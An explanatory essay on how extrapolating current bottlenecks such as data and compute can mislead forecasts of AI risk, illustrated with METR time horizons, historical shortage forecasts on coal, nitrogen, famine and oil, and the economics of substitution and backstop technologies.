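# When extrapolating the current bottleneck misleads forecasts of AI risk

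## What a forecast built on a bottleneck assumes

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs does little to increase output. A forecast of AI risk gives a probability, date or size for a harm, or for a capability that would make the harm possible. Many such forecasts assume that whatever limits AI today, such as training text, chips, electricity or skilled people, will keep limiting it, and conclude that the harm is distant or unlikely.

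An early example is Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate of which occupations computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer has managed to write down as rules, which was a fair description of most software at the time. Deep learning then removed the need for programmers to write those rules, because a network picks up patterns from examples. Tasks that no one can fully spell out, such as answering questions or drawing pictures, came within reach of machines. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, treats this reasoning as one of several related mistakes that picture future AI as a better version of present AI. In all of his cases the assumption failed, so they show how the reasoning works but not how often such assumptions hold.

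Written out, with X for the scarce input, it goes like this:

1. X limits output now.
2. The supply of X will grow slowly.
3. The amount of X that goes into each unit of output will not fall much.
4. Nothing will replace X.
5. Therefore output will stall, and so will any risk that depends on it.

As far as output goes, the argument is sound in form. If nothing replaces X, then

output ≤ (supply of X) ÷ (X per unit of output),

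and premises 2 and 3 keep the right-hand side roughly still. Premise 1 adds that output has already reached this ceiling, so that the stall starts now and not in ten years. The step from output to risk is looser, since a harm may depend on something other than the output that the forecaster has measured.

Evidence for premises 1 and 2 is usually good because analysts can count web pages, chips leaving the factory and power stations under construction, and can observe how performance changes when one of these runs short. Premises 3 and 4 are about methods, and analysts can't count the ones nobody has invented yet. Written arguments tend to leave these two premises out, which makes the forecast look like simple arithmetic.

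Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years has the same gap, though it concerns growth rather than harm. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20 percent of US tasks by wages, automation would pay for itself on 23 percent of those, and costs on the automated tasks would fall by about 15 percent. Automation would then cover 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of tasks and raise productivity on each by about 17.6 percent, for an overall gain of roughly 0.8 percent. Published studies support the first two figures, but the forecast also depends on an unstated assumption that the share of tasks estimated for the language models of 2023 will still be right a decade later.

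Some forecasters state the premises that others leave out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that, if trends continued, training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It also named several ways progress might continue anyway, so the dates are only part of the forecast. People still argue from bottlenecks. In November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the finding of Stanford's long-running study of AI that scaling is hitting limits.

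### What goes into a model

A language model reads text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text, token by token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts.

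A scaling law is a measured relationship between inputs such as training compute and a model's performance. When training compute increases tenfold, performance improves by a roughly predictable amount. This pattern has held across six orders of magnitude in model size, which is a large part of why people regard text and chips as the inputs that matter. But it is an observed pattern, and it could break at sizes nobody has tried.

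Two further inputs come after pre-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. "Reasoning" models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps first. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages, although bigger pre-training runs still help.

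Forecasters also need a measure of output, and a widely used one is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of five hours therefore describes the difficulty of the work, and the model usually finishes much faster than the human did.

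Time horizons are a rough measure. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under two hours to more than twenty. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Three ways a constraint eases

The inequality above leaves three ways out, and they are easy to confuse because people describe all of them as "solving" the bottleneck.

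The supply of X, the limiting input, may grow. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to a survey by Bengio and colleagues, because companies bought more chips and built more data centres. Each unit of output may also require less of X. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls between twofold and sixfold a year. If it falls threefold a year, the same chips can do after two years what would once have taken nine times as many. Finally, a different input may replace X, as learning from examples replaced hand-written rules.

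These ways around a bottleneck show up in different data. New supply is visible in prices, orders and building sites, and efficiency gains appear in the cost of training a model of a given standard. A replacement for the scarce input may not show up in the figures for that input. Human text, for example, can stay just as scarce while models improve by practising on problems that a program can mark.

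Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, relies on this last possibility. *强化学习之父* (金, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a July 2026 speech in which he argued that training on human data has reached its ceiling and that systems which learn from their own interaction with the world will take over. He accepts premise 1 but denies premise 4, so people can agree about the bottleneck and still disagree about the forecast. His examples, the Go program AlphaGo and the mathematics system AlphaProof, come from fields where a win or a valid proof is easy to recognise. Elsewhere the substitute looks weaker so far. METR's November 2026 tests included asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).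 A replacement for X may therefore exist but cover only part of what X used to do.

### How the limit moves

A toy example shows what happens after a constraint eases. Suppose that AI progress takes two inputs, compute and text, and that neither can stand in for the other. Measure each by the output it could support, so that

output = min(compute, text).

Suppose compute starts at 40 and doubles every year, while text starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year. In year 4, a new method makes every token ten times as useful.

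| Year | Compute supports | Text supports | Output | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 | compute |
| 1 | 80 | 110 | 80 | compute |
| 2 | 160 | 121 | 121 | text |
| 3 | 320 | 133 | 133 | text |
| 4 | 640 | 1,464 | 640 | compute |

A forecaster in year 1 who expects output to keep doubling projects 160 for year 2, which is too high because text has become the limit. In year 3, another forecaster correctly identifies text as the limit and projects 146 for year 4. Actual output is 640, more than four times that projection, but it does not rise tenfold because compute becomes the limit at that level. If the same method had arrived in year 1, output would have stayed at 80.

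Real inputs are seldom this rigid. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have lately advanced about twice as fast as before, and estimates that this required AI to speed up the researchers' labour perhaps tenfold. Such a speed-up would have added nothing if compute for experiments had been a strict limit, as in the table, and would have far more than doubled progress if labour had been the only limit. But Cotra derives the tenfold figure from the twofold one by assuming, among other things, that labour and experiment compute count about equally in finding better algorithms, so the two figures cannot be used to test that assumption. The separate support is an informal estimate from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. How far a real case lies from the strict minimum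 depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another.

### Extrapolating a trend and extrapolating a limit

A forecaster who expects a bottleneck to slow growth assumes that the current shortage, unlike earlier ones, will not be relieved. Extrapolating the growth trend also requires an assumption about shortages, which forecasters often make without noticing. They assume that whatever relieved the earlier shortages will keep doing so.

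Nobody can tell from the growth curve which of them is right while growth continues. METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons rather than an S-curve because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Anyone who forecasts a ceiling before growth has slowed must therefore derive it from an argument about inputs, and the forecast is only as reliable as premises 1 to 4.

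*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. This reasoning is sensible, because a company can multiply a budget by ten when it is 2 percent of the total but not when it is half. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the same pace for November 2026. The slowdown had therefore not come by then, though the forecast allows for it to come in 2027.

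Trend forecasters have had trouble too. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the best models had one of around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 Cotra started from that long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration, and guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a new model had already been measured at about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Faisal's November figure, about one working week, is near the top of Cotra's range.

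Others find the extrapolations too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on research tasks. At 80 percent success, he finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The two complaints are compatible because Cotra underestimated progress on well-specified benchmark tasks, while Naam is talking about messier work. Erdil makes a similar distinction. He thinks trends work well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it cannot yet do at all, where he would reason from how hard the task is and what resources it demands.

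### How the risk forecast goes wrong

An error about inputs becomes an error about risk in one of three ways.

The risk may come sooner than forecast, as in year 4 of the table, where the forecaster correctly identified the bottleneck and its growth rate but a new method made both irrelevant. Safeguards scheduled for the later date would then not be ready.

Risk may also grow by a route that nobody is monitoring. Suppose an agency tracks the size of pre-training runs because it believes that dangerous capability requires a large one. The agency can miss gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. It can also miss distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, for which Bengio and colleagues cite cases that needed as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot improve the best models, but it can give many more people access to existing capabilities.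 A harm that depends on how many people have a capability can therefore grow while the best models stay the same. This can happen even if the forecast gives the right date for the capability that the agency chose to track.

The remaining error is the opposite one, expecting a large change when someone relieves a constraint that was not binding. Little changes in that case, as when the tenfold saving on text arrives in year 1 of the table. Medical AI is a real example. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that match human accuracy at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. A forecast that treated accuracy as the last obstacle would predict job losses among diagnosticians years too early.

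## Checking the record: shortages that substitutes ended and shortages that lasted

Forecasts of shortage are much older than AI, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Four of the most famous concern British coal, wheat, the world's food and American oil. All four authors took a position on substitutes, though later accounts often omit it.

### British coal, 1865

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep growing when nearly all its industry ran on coal. Output had grown 3.26 percent a year from 1854, when reliable figures began, to 1863, and 3.7 percent a year between the boom years of 1854 and 1861. Jevons assumed 3.5 percent. At that rate, annual output would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million tons in 1961, and total output over 110 years would be about 100 billion tons. The geologist Edward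 Hull had estimated that 83 billion tons of coal lay within 4,000 feet of the surface.

In the preface to his second edition, Jevons called the coal mines "literally inexhaustible" because miners would never reach the bottom, so he was not predicting that they would be empty by 1970. He expected deeper mines to make coal more expensive, perhaps within a lifetime, and the higher price to end Britain's industrial lead. The size of the stock hardly mattered to this argument, because with consumption growing 3.5 percent a year, 50 percent more coal would last only 11 or 12 years longer.

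Jevons also addressed efficiency and substitutes, which forecasters tend to skip. He thought steam engines could become about three times as efficient, but that people would find so many new uses for cheaper power that total coal consumption would rise. In a chapter on substitutes, he wrote that the Dowlais ironworks alone would need 1,000 large windmills, and that replacing coal with timber would take forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. He considered petroleum better than coal for many purposes, but called it "the Essence of Coal" and believed its supply was smaller and less certain. He allowed that people might some day collect the sun's rays, but added that this would not help Britain, which has no advantage in sunshine.

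Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, call Jevons's calculations "stunningly wrong" and say that his chief mistake was to underestimate petroleum and hydroelectric power. That explains how Britain eventually managed without coal, but not much about the first 85 years. According to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019), coal met more than 95 percent of British energy demand in 1900, still around 90 percent in 1950, and almost half in 1970. Output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, when Jevons's growth rate would have taken it to about 500 million. Growth in demand therefore fell short of the extrapolation long before oil or gas had replaced much coal inside Britain.

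His record is therefore mixed. Growth in coal stopped within a century, and the United States overtook Britain in making iron, as he had warned. But Britain went on getting richer, and the coal imports he had dismissed as commercially impossible have exceeded British production since 2001.

### Wheat and nitrogen, 1898

Thirty-three years later the chemist William Crookes made a similar calculation about bread. In his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), he counted 516.5 million wheat-eaters and estimated, country by country, that wheat growers could add about 100 million acres in total. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that would feed the growing population until 1931. The Spectator promptly compared the speech to Jevons's "sensational predictions".

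After 1931 farmers would have to grow more wheat on each acre, which would take more nitrogen in a form that plants can absorb. In trials at Rothamsted, an English research farm, a field had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre without manure and 36.4 when dressed with nitrate of soda and other minerals. Crookes calculated that raising the world average to 20 bushels would take 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Almost all nitrate came from one desert in Chile, which exported about a tenth of that amount. On a generous estimate, the Chilean deposits would last fifty years at that rate of export and four years at the rate he thought necessary.

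So far this is a standard bottleneck forecast, but Crookes denied the last premise. Air is mostly nitrogen, and he told chemists that a cheap way to "fix" it, or combine it with other elements, was one of the great discoveries they had yet to make. He proposed using an electric arc, which can burn nitrogen in air, and estimated that with cheap power from Niagara Falls this would cost no more than £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

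Chemists found several ways to fix nitrogen from the air. The Norwegian engineer Sam Eyde developed the arc method with the physicist Kristian Birkeland, and Hydro's *1900 On the brink of famine*, a history by the company that Eyde founded, links his efforts to Crookes's appeal. Crookes was right that a substitute would come, but the process that came to dominate was not the one he had backed. Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen over a catalyst, at about 500 degrees and up to 200 atmospheres, to make ammonia. He demonstrated the process to the German chemical company BASF in July 1909. Carl Bosch then solved the engineering, and commercial production began on 9 September 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's speech (Smil, 1999). Ekstrand (1920), in the *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's Nobel Prize, put the cost of nitrate made by the arc method and by Haber's process within 3 percent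 of each other. Haber's process did not need cheap hydroelectric power, so any country could use it.

This is the clearest case of a forecast meant to bring about its own remedy, though how much it contributed is uncertain. Hydro has an obvious interest in telling a good founding story. Haber pointed to the growing demand for nitrogen, which he could have seen without Crookes. Synthetic nitrogen also doesn't fully explain why 1931 passed without a famine. Wheat farmers faced a glut and collapsing prices that year, while most of the growth in fertiliser use was still to come, so Crookes had also been too pessimistic about land and yields.

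Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process fed 48 percent of humanity by 2008. The same ammonia, turned into nitric acid, makes explosives. When the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, the new factories kept its army supplied, and Erisman and colleagues think this may have prevented a quick Allied victory. They link ammonia-based munitions to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century conflicts. That figure seems to include most of the century's war deaths, many of which would have happened with other weapons, so it doesn't measure how many deaths ammonia caused. Still, the nitrate shortage had limited both food and munitions. Crookes had noticed the connection and listed "the extinction of gunpowder" among the losses to fear. A forecaster who looked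 only at hunger would have concluded that the new process only reduced risk.

### Famine, 1968

*The Population Bomb*, by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opens by saying that the battle to feed humanity is over. As quoted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), it predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs" begun now. A later version, quoted in the 2026 obituary essay *False Prophets of Doom*, extends the period to the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich extrapolated population growth against a food supply that he thought could not keep up, and he ruled out in advance any remedy from crash programs.

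Farmers were already planting higher-yielding crops that would relieve the shortage. Plant breeders in Mexico had produced short-stemmed wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, and India had imported shiploads of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. New rice varieties also raised harvests in much of Asia. These crops yield much more when heavily fertilised, so they depended on synthetic nitrogen, the earlier solution to Crookes's problem. Smil notes that for decades nearly all the nitrogen added to fields in China, Egypt and Indonesia has been synthetic.

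Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed millions of people, a terrible toll but about a hundredth of what Ehrlich had forecast. Hunger short of famine lasted much longer, and Erisman and colleagues cite a count of about 850 million undernourished people in the 2000s. Forty years after the book appeared, Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal, that it remained a useful lens "despite its flaws". But its forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s was wrong. It is also hard to credit its warning with producing the remedy, since the new seeds came first.

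### American oil, 1956

In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting that American oil production would soon peak. He reasoned that production of a finite resource starts and ends at zero, and that the area under the production curve must equal all the oil that anyone will ever extract. If production has been climbing steeply, an estimate of that total leaves only a narrow range of dates for the peak. Hubbert calculated that production would peak in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only five years, for much the same reason that extra coal added so little time in Jevons's calculation.

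American oil production peaked in 1970, within the range of dates that *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) attributes to Hubbert, but at a level about 17 percent above his higher curve. It then fell, with interruptions, from 9.6 million barrels a day to about 5 million in 2008. Meanwhile, drillers learned to turn a well sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, releasing oil that Hubbert's 1956 estimate of the total had not included. American production passed its 1970 level in 2018.

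The title of Hubbert's 1956 paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, names the replacement he expected, but nuclear power has replaced fossil fuels only in part. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* notes that his oil forecast assumed the technology and rate of discovery of his day, and that he never said oil was running out. Anyone who planned American oil imports around his curve would have done well for half a century, but the forecast then proved wrong, so how accurate it looks depends on the year in which one checks it.

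### How long relief took

| Forecast | The author on substitutes | What eased the shortage | Delay after the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1865 | Examined them and found none adequate | Oil, gas, nuclear power and renewables | About 105 years until coal supplied under half of British energy |
| Nitrogen, 1898 | Called for one and proposed a method | Ammonia made from air | 15 years to the first full-scale production |
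| Food, 1968 | Said no crash program could help | High-yield wheat and rice, with fertiliser | None, as planting had begun |
| US oil, 1956 | Expected nuclear power to take over | New ways to extract oil from shale | 62 years until output passed the old peak |

The delays measure slightly different things, since a first factory opens long before the food supply changes. Even so, they vary too widely to support the usual lesson that human ingenuity will produce a substitute in time. A substitute that arrives after sixty years makes no difference to a forecast that covers a decade. Ten years after each forecast, coal still dominated British energy, most of the world's traded nitrate still came from Chile, and American oil output had not yet peaked. Only Ehrlich's forecast had clearly begun to fail by then.

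Even a careful search for substitutes did not guarantee a good forecast. Jevons searched much harder than Ehrlich did, but he compared the alternatives to coal at the prices and known reserves of 1865. Petroleum then cost about £15 a ton, and he had no way to know how much of it lay underground.

### Limits that lasted

Computer processors supply a case in which the limit is still in place. A chip's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second. On Intel's desktop processors it rose from 33 million in 1990 to 3.8 billion in late 2004, more than a hundredfold, and the industry expected it to keep rising. The increase relied on engineers making transistors smaller and lowering their voltage at the same time. The power a chip uses in switching is roughly

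power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

so each cut in voltage left room for a faster clock. By about 2005 voltages could not fall much further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. A faster clock then meant more heat than an ordinary computer could get rid of. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

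Manufacturers worked around the limit by putting several processors on each chip. How much this helps depends on the program. If a share p of the work can be split among n processors, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, adding processors can never make it more than ten times faster, because the last tenth still has to run in sequence. Training a neural network is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, almost all of which can run in parallel, so AI gained far more from added processors than many older programs did. A forecaster in 2005 who said that clock speeds would stall was right, but one who concluded that computing would stall too was wrong about highly parallel work and nearly right about work that has to run mostly in sequence.

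The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador fared worse. Catches reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers crowded the grounds. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and its scientists then overestimated how fast the stock was recovering. They relied partly on trawlers' catch per hour of fishing, which stayed high because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals that crews could find with sonar. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs. The closure lasted until 2024, when Canada allowed a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes.

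Better technology made the cod shortage worse. A more efficient trawler takes more fish out of the same breeding stock, and the high catches hid the decline from the people measuring it. Shoppers bought other white fish, and Newfoundland's boats turned to crab and shrimp, which eventually earned more than cod had. These substitutes replaced cod as food and as income for the industry, but they didn't restore the cod or the villages that had lived on it.

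### The bet on metal prices

In October 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought ingenuity would outrun scarcity, made a bet with Ehrlich. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* describes how Simon let Ehrlich choose the commodities and dates. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 notionally on each. Simon would pay the difference if their inflation-adjusted prices had risen after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if they had fallen. According to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*, world population grew by about 850 million during the decade, yet the basket's inflation-adjusted price fell by 36 percent and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The cheque was for 36 percent of nearly $1,600, which is what $1,000 in 1980 was worth in 1990 money.

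Simon's win, often cited as evidence that scarcity solves itself, looks less convincing when the bet is repeated over other periods. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated it with the same metals on prices from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and by a wide margin. In Hannah Ritchie's 2024 version, discussed in Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, the winner changes from one decade to the next as prices swing. Ten-year bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years of prices, so a century of data provides only about ten separate trials, despite the many possible start dates.

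In *Luck or insight?*, Pooley and Tupy (2020) defended Simon against the charge that he was lucky and extended the data to 2019. Human Progress, an advocacy project, finds that since 1900 the abundance of the five metals has grown 36.5 percent faster than population. It measures abundance by how much metal an hour's pay will buy, whereas the bet concerned inflation-adjusted prices. When wages rise faster than metal prices, metal becomes more affordable even if its real price also rises, so both sides can be right about the same century.

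*Better lucky than good*, by Emmett and Grabowski, analyses the Simon–Ehrlich wager as a short sale, in which a trader sells something he does not own and hopes to buy it back for less. On this reading, the result depends heavily on the starting price, and metals were expensive in 1980. The result is also weak evidence about substitution, because the bet would pay out the same way whether a metal's price fell because manufacturers had replaced it, a new mine had opened or the economy was in recession. According to Econlib, Simon always admitted he could lose.

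### Why famous cases give no base rate

The coal, nitrogen, food and oil forecasts are a poor basis for estimating the base rate, which is the share of shortage forecasts that fail because the shortage eases. All four shortages eased in the end, but people remember these forecasts largely because they failed or because a dramatic invention followed. Correct forecasts that an input would stay scarce rarely make a good story, so they are more likely to be forgotten.

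Suppose experts have made 100 forecasts of shortage, of which 30 failed and 70 held, and people still talk about half of the failures but only a tenth of the forecasts that held. Someone who studies the remembered cases will find 15 failures and 7 successes and conclude that such forecasts fail about two times in three, when the true rate is 30 percent. Nobody knows the actual odds of a forecast being remembered, so nobody can calculate a correction for this bias. The bias can also favor forecasts that held, because a collapse like that of the cod is memorable too, and a history written by fisheries scientists might cover little besides collapses.

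Four cases would be too few even without this problem. If half of all shortages eased, a random sample of four would consist entirely of shortages that eased one time in sixteen.

A fair sample would have to start from a list that someone compiled without knowing the outcomes. The 1952 report of President Truman's commission on raw materials, which projected American needs for many materials to 1975, could supply such a list. So could a collection of every shortage forecast published in one journal over a decade. Each forecast would need a date and a quantity so that it could be checked. Ten forecasts of a shortage of the same metal in the same year would count as roughly one case. Coders would also have to record why each forecast failed, since a failure caused by slow demand, as with British coal, isn't evidence about whether substitutes tend to appear.

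Warnings need to be scored differently from other forecasts because they can lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. If Crookes's speech did speed up the search for synthetic nitrogen, marking it as a failed forecast would penalize him for a warning that worked. But the famine never came, so marking it as correct would also be wrong. It is probably best to record what he said would happen if nobody acted, and whether anyone did.

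Forecasts should also be marked at several fixed intervals, say 5, 10, 20 and 50 years after publication. Hubbert's forecast passes at 5, 10 and 20 years but is close to failing at 50, when shale drilling was just starting to raise output. The sample should also include shortages that have not yet eased, recorded as ongoing. Leaving them out would make relief look quicker and more certain than it is.

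Nobody seems to have systematically studied forecasts of shortage in this way. The reruns of the metals bet come closest, because they include every starting year, not just the memorable ones. But they cover only five metals, and they track prices but don't record what anyone had predicted or whether substitutes caused the price changes.

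## Testing whether another input can replace the scarce one

Since no reliable base rate exists, a forecaster has to examine how well something else could replace the scarce input in each particular case. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When the price of one input rises by 1 percent relative to the price of a second, buyers shift towards the second, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio between the two quantities changes. A σ of 0 means that buyers can't shift at all, as in the toy example where output was the smaller of what compute and text could support. A very high σ means that the inputs are almost interchangeable.

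### The constant-elasticity formula

The constant-elasticity production function shows what σ implies for output:

Y = [a × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Z^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is output, X is the scarce input and Z is the other input. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much X matters when the two are in balance. "Constant elasticity" means σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where the outer exponent divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = X^a × Z^(1 − a).

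If the inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, output is also 1. If X then stays at 1 while Z increases, the formula with σ = 0.5 reduces to Y = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/Z), so a tenfold increase in Z raises output to 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82.

| Elasticity | Output at Z = 1.1 | Output at Z = 10 | Output at Z = 100 | Ceiling on output | Share of spending on X at Z = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
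| 1 | 1.049 | 3.16 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 1.049 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none | 9% |

At Z = 100, output in the bottom row is 15 times that in the top row, but a 10 percent increase in Z from the starting point has almost the same effect in all three rows. For a small change, each extra unit of Z adds (1 − a) × (Y/Z)^(1/σ) to output. Y and Z are both 1 at the starting point, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so each extra unit adds 0.5 for any value of σ.

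Past data are therefore a poor guide when the inputs have grown in step. A company that always doubles Z along with X cannot tell from its own records whether Z could have replaced X. To estimate σ, an analyst needs cases in which one input became much scarcer than the other, or an experiment that sharply cuts a process's supply of X.

How spending is split between the inputs is another clue to whether one can replace the other. The last column of the table shows this split, assuming each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. As the other input becomes abundant, the scarce input's share of spending grows if σ is below 1 and shrinks if σ is above 1.

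When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be too high to matter. With equal weights and σ = 0.9, output can never pass 512 times its starting level. At Z = 100 it reaches about 7.5 times that level, not far below the 10 times that σ = 1 would give. Showing that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to establish a limit that matters, and a forecaster also has to say how far below 1 it is.

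### Essential inputs and backstop technologies

In a 1974 study of how fast a society should use up a finite resource, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal called an input essential if output is zero without it. In the worked example, X is essential when σ is 0.5 or 1, because setting X to zero reduces output to zero. When σ is 2 and Z is 100, output is still 25 without X, so X is not essential.

At σ = 1, X is essential, meaning nothing can be produced without it, but it puts no ceiling on output because more Z can make up for less X as long as some X remains. So a forecaster who shows that an input is essential hasn't shown that its scarcity will stop growth.

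People also tend to call a particular product essential when they mean the job it does. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, the economist William Nordhaus (1973) accepted that physics makes energy essential for heating houses or producing aluminium, but pointed out that oil is only one source of it. The long-run outlook depended on whether a "backstop technology" existed, meaning a set of processes that can meet the whole demand and draws on a practically unlimited resource. A backstop may cost far more than current methods. For cars, Nordhaus estimated that the resources then economical to recover would last about seventy years, while electricity from breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, could power them for about 100 million years.

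A backstop also affects prices long before anyone uses it. In Nordhaus's simplest example, oil costs nothing to extract but will run out at date T, when the backstop takes over at price p(T). An owner can sell oil now and earn interest at rate r, or wait. Both choices pay equally well only if today's price is

p(0) = p(T) × e^(−rT).

If the interest rate is 10 percent and the switch to the backstop is 23 years away, oil sells for a tenth of the backstop's price. If new discoveries double the wait, oil sells for a hundredth of that price.

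The price of an input is therefore a bad early warning of a shortage. Suppose extraction costs make up 95 percent of the price and the premium for scarcity only 5 percent. Nordhaus calculated that, at 10 percent interest, the price would rise by 8 percent in the first decade, 19 percent in the second, and 41, 76 and 112 percent over the next three. Someone looking at the first twenty years would see little sign of a shortage. Real markets may give even less warning, since Nordhaus thought few investors check whether supplies will last for decades.

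He graded the candidates by stage of development, from A for technologies in wide use to D for speculative ones. We can now use his table to test how useful such grades are. It included options for replacing ordinary oil in cars, with costs in 1970 dollars per million Btu, a unit of heat. Oil from new American fields cost $0.42 or more.

| Candidate | Stage in 1973 | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
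| Oil from mined and heated shale | Pilot plants (B) | 0.96 for rich rock | Stayed marginal |
| Synthetic crude oil from coal | In development (C) | 1.31 | The United States gave up after about a decade |
| Electric cars with power from breeder reactors | In development (C) | 3.12 for the electricity | Over a fifth of new cars sold in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid, with power from other sources |
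| Hydrogen | Speculative (D) | 5.46 | Remains rare |

Nordhaus called it "a safe bet" that no exotic technology would dominate within ten years, and he was right. But his ranking was a poor guide over fifty years, because the cheapest and most developed options were never widely adopted. He left solar power out of the model because the equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as conventional plant, yet it has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. The United States, meanwhile, turned away from breeder reactors, partly for fear that they would spread material for nuclear weapons. Verbruggen, an energy economist, values the idea of a backstop but calls the choice of nuclear power for the role unfounded. It is easier to forecast that some backstop will exist than to forecast which one, and Nordhaus's model gave a sensible answer to whether energy would run out but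 a bad one to which industry would replace oil.

### How scarcity directs invention

So far we have treated σ as a fixed property of a process, but a shortage gives people a reason to change the process. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a business wants to cut its total costs and does not care which input the saving comes from. If so, expensive labour alone would not give it a reason to seek labour-saving machines in particular.

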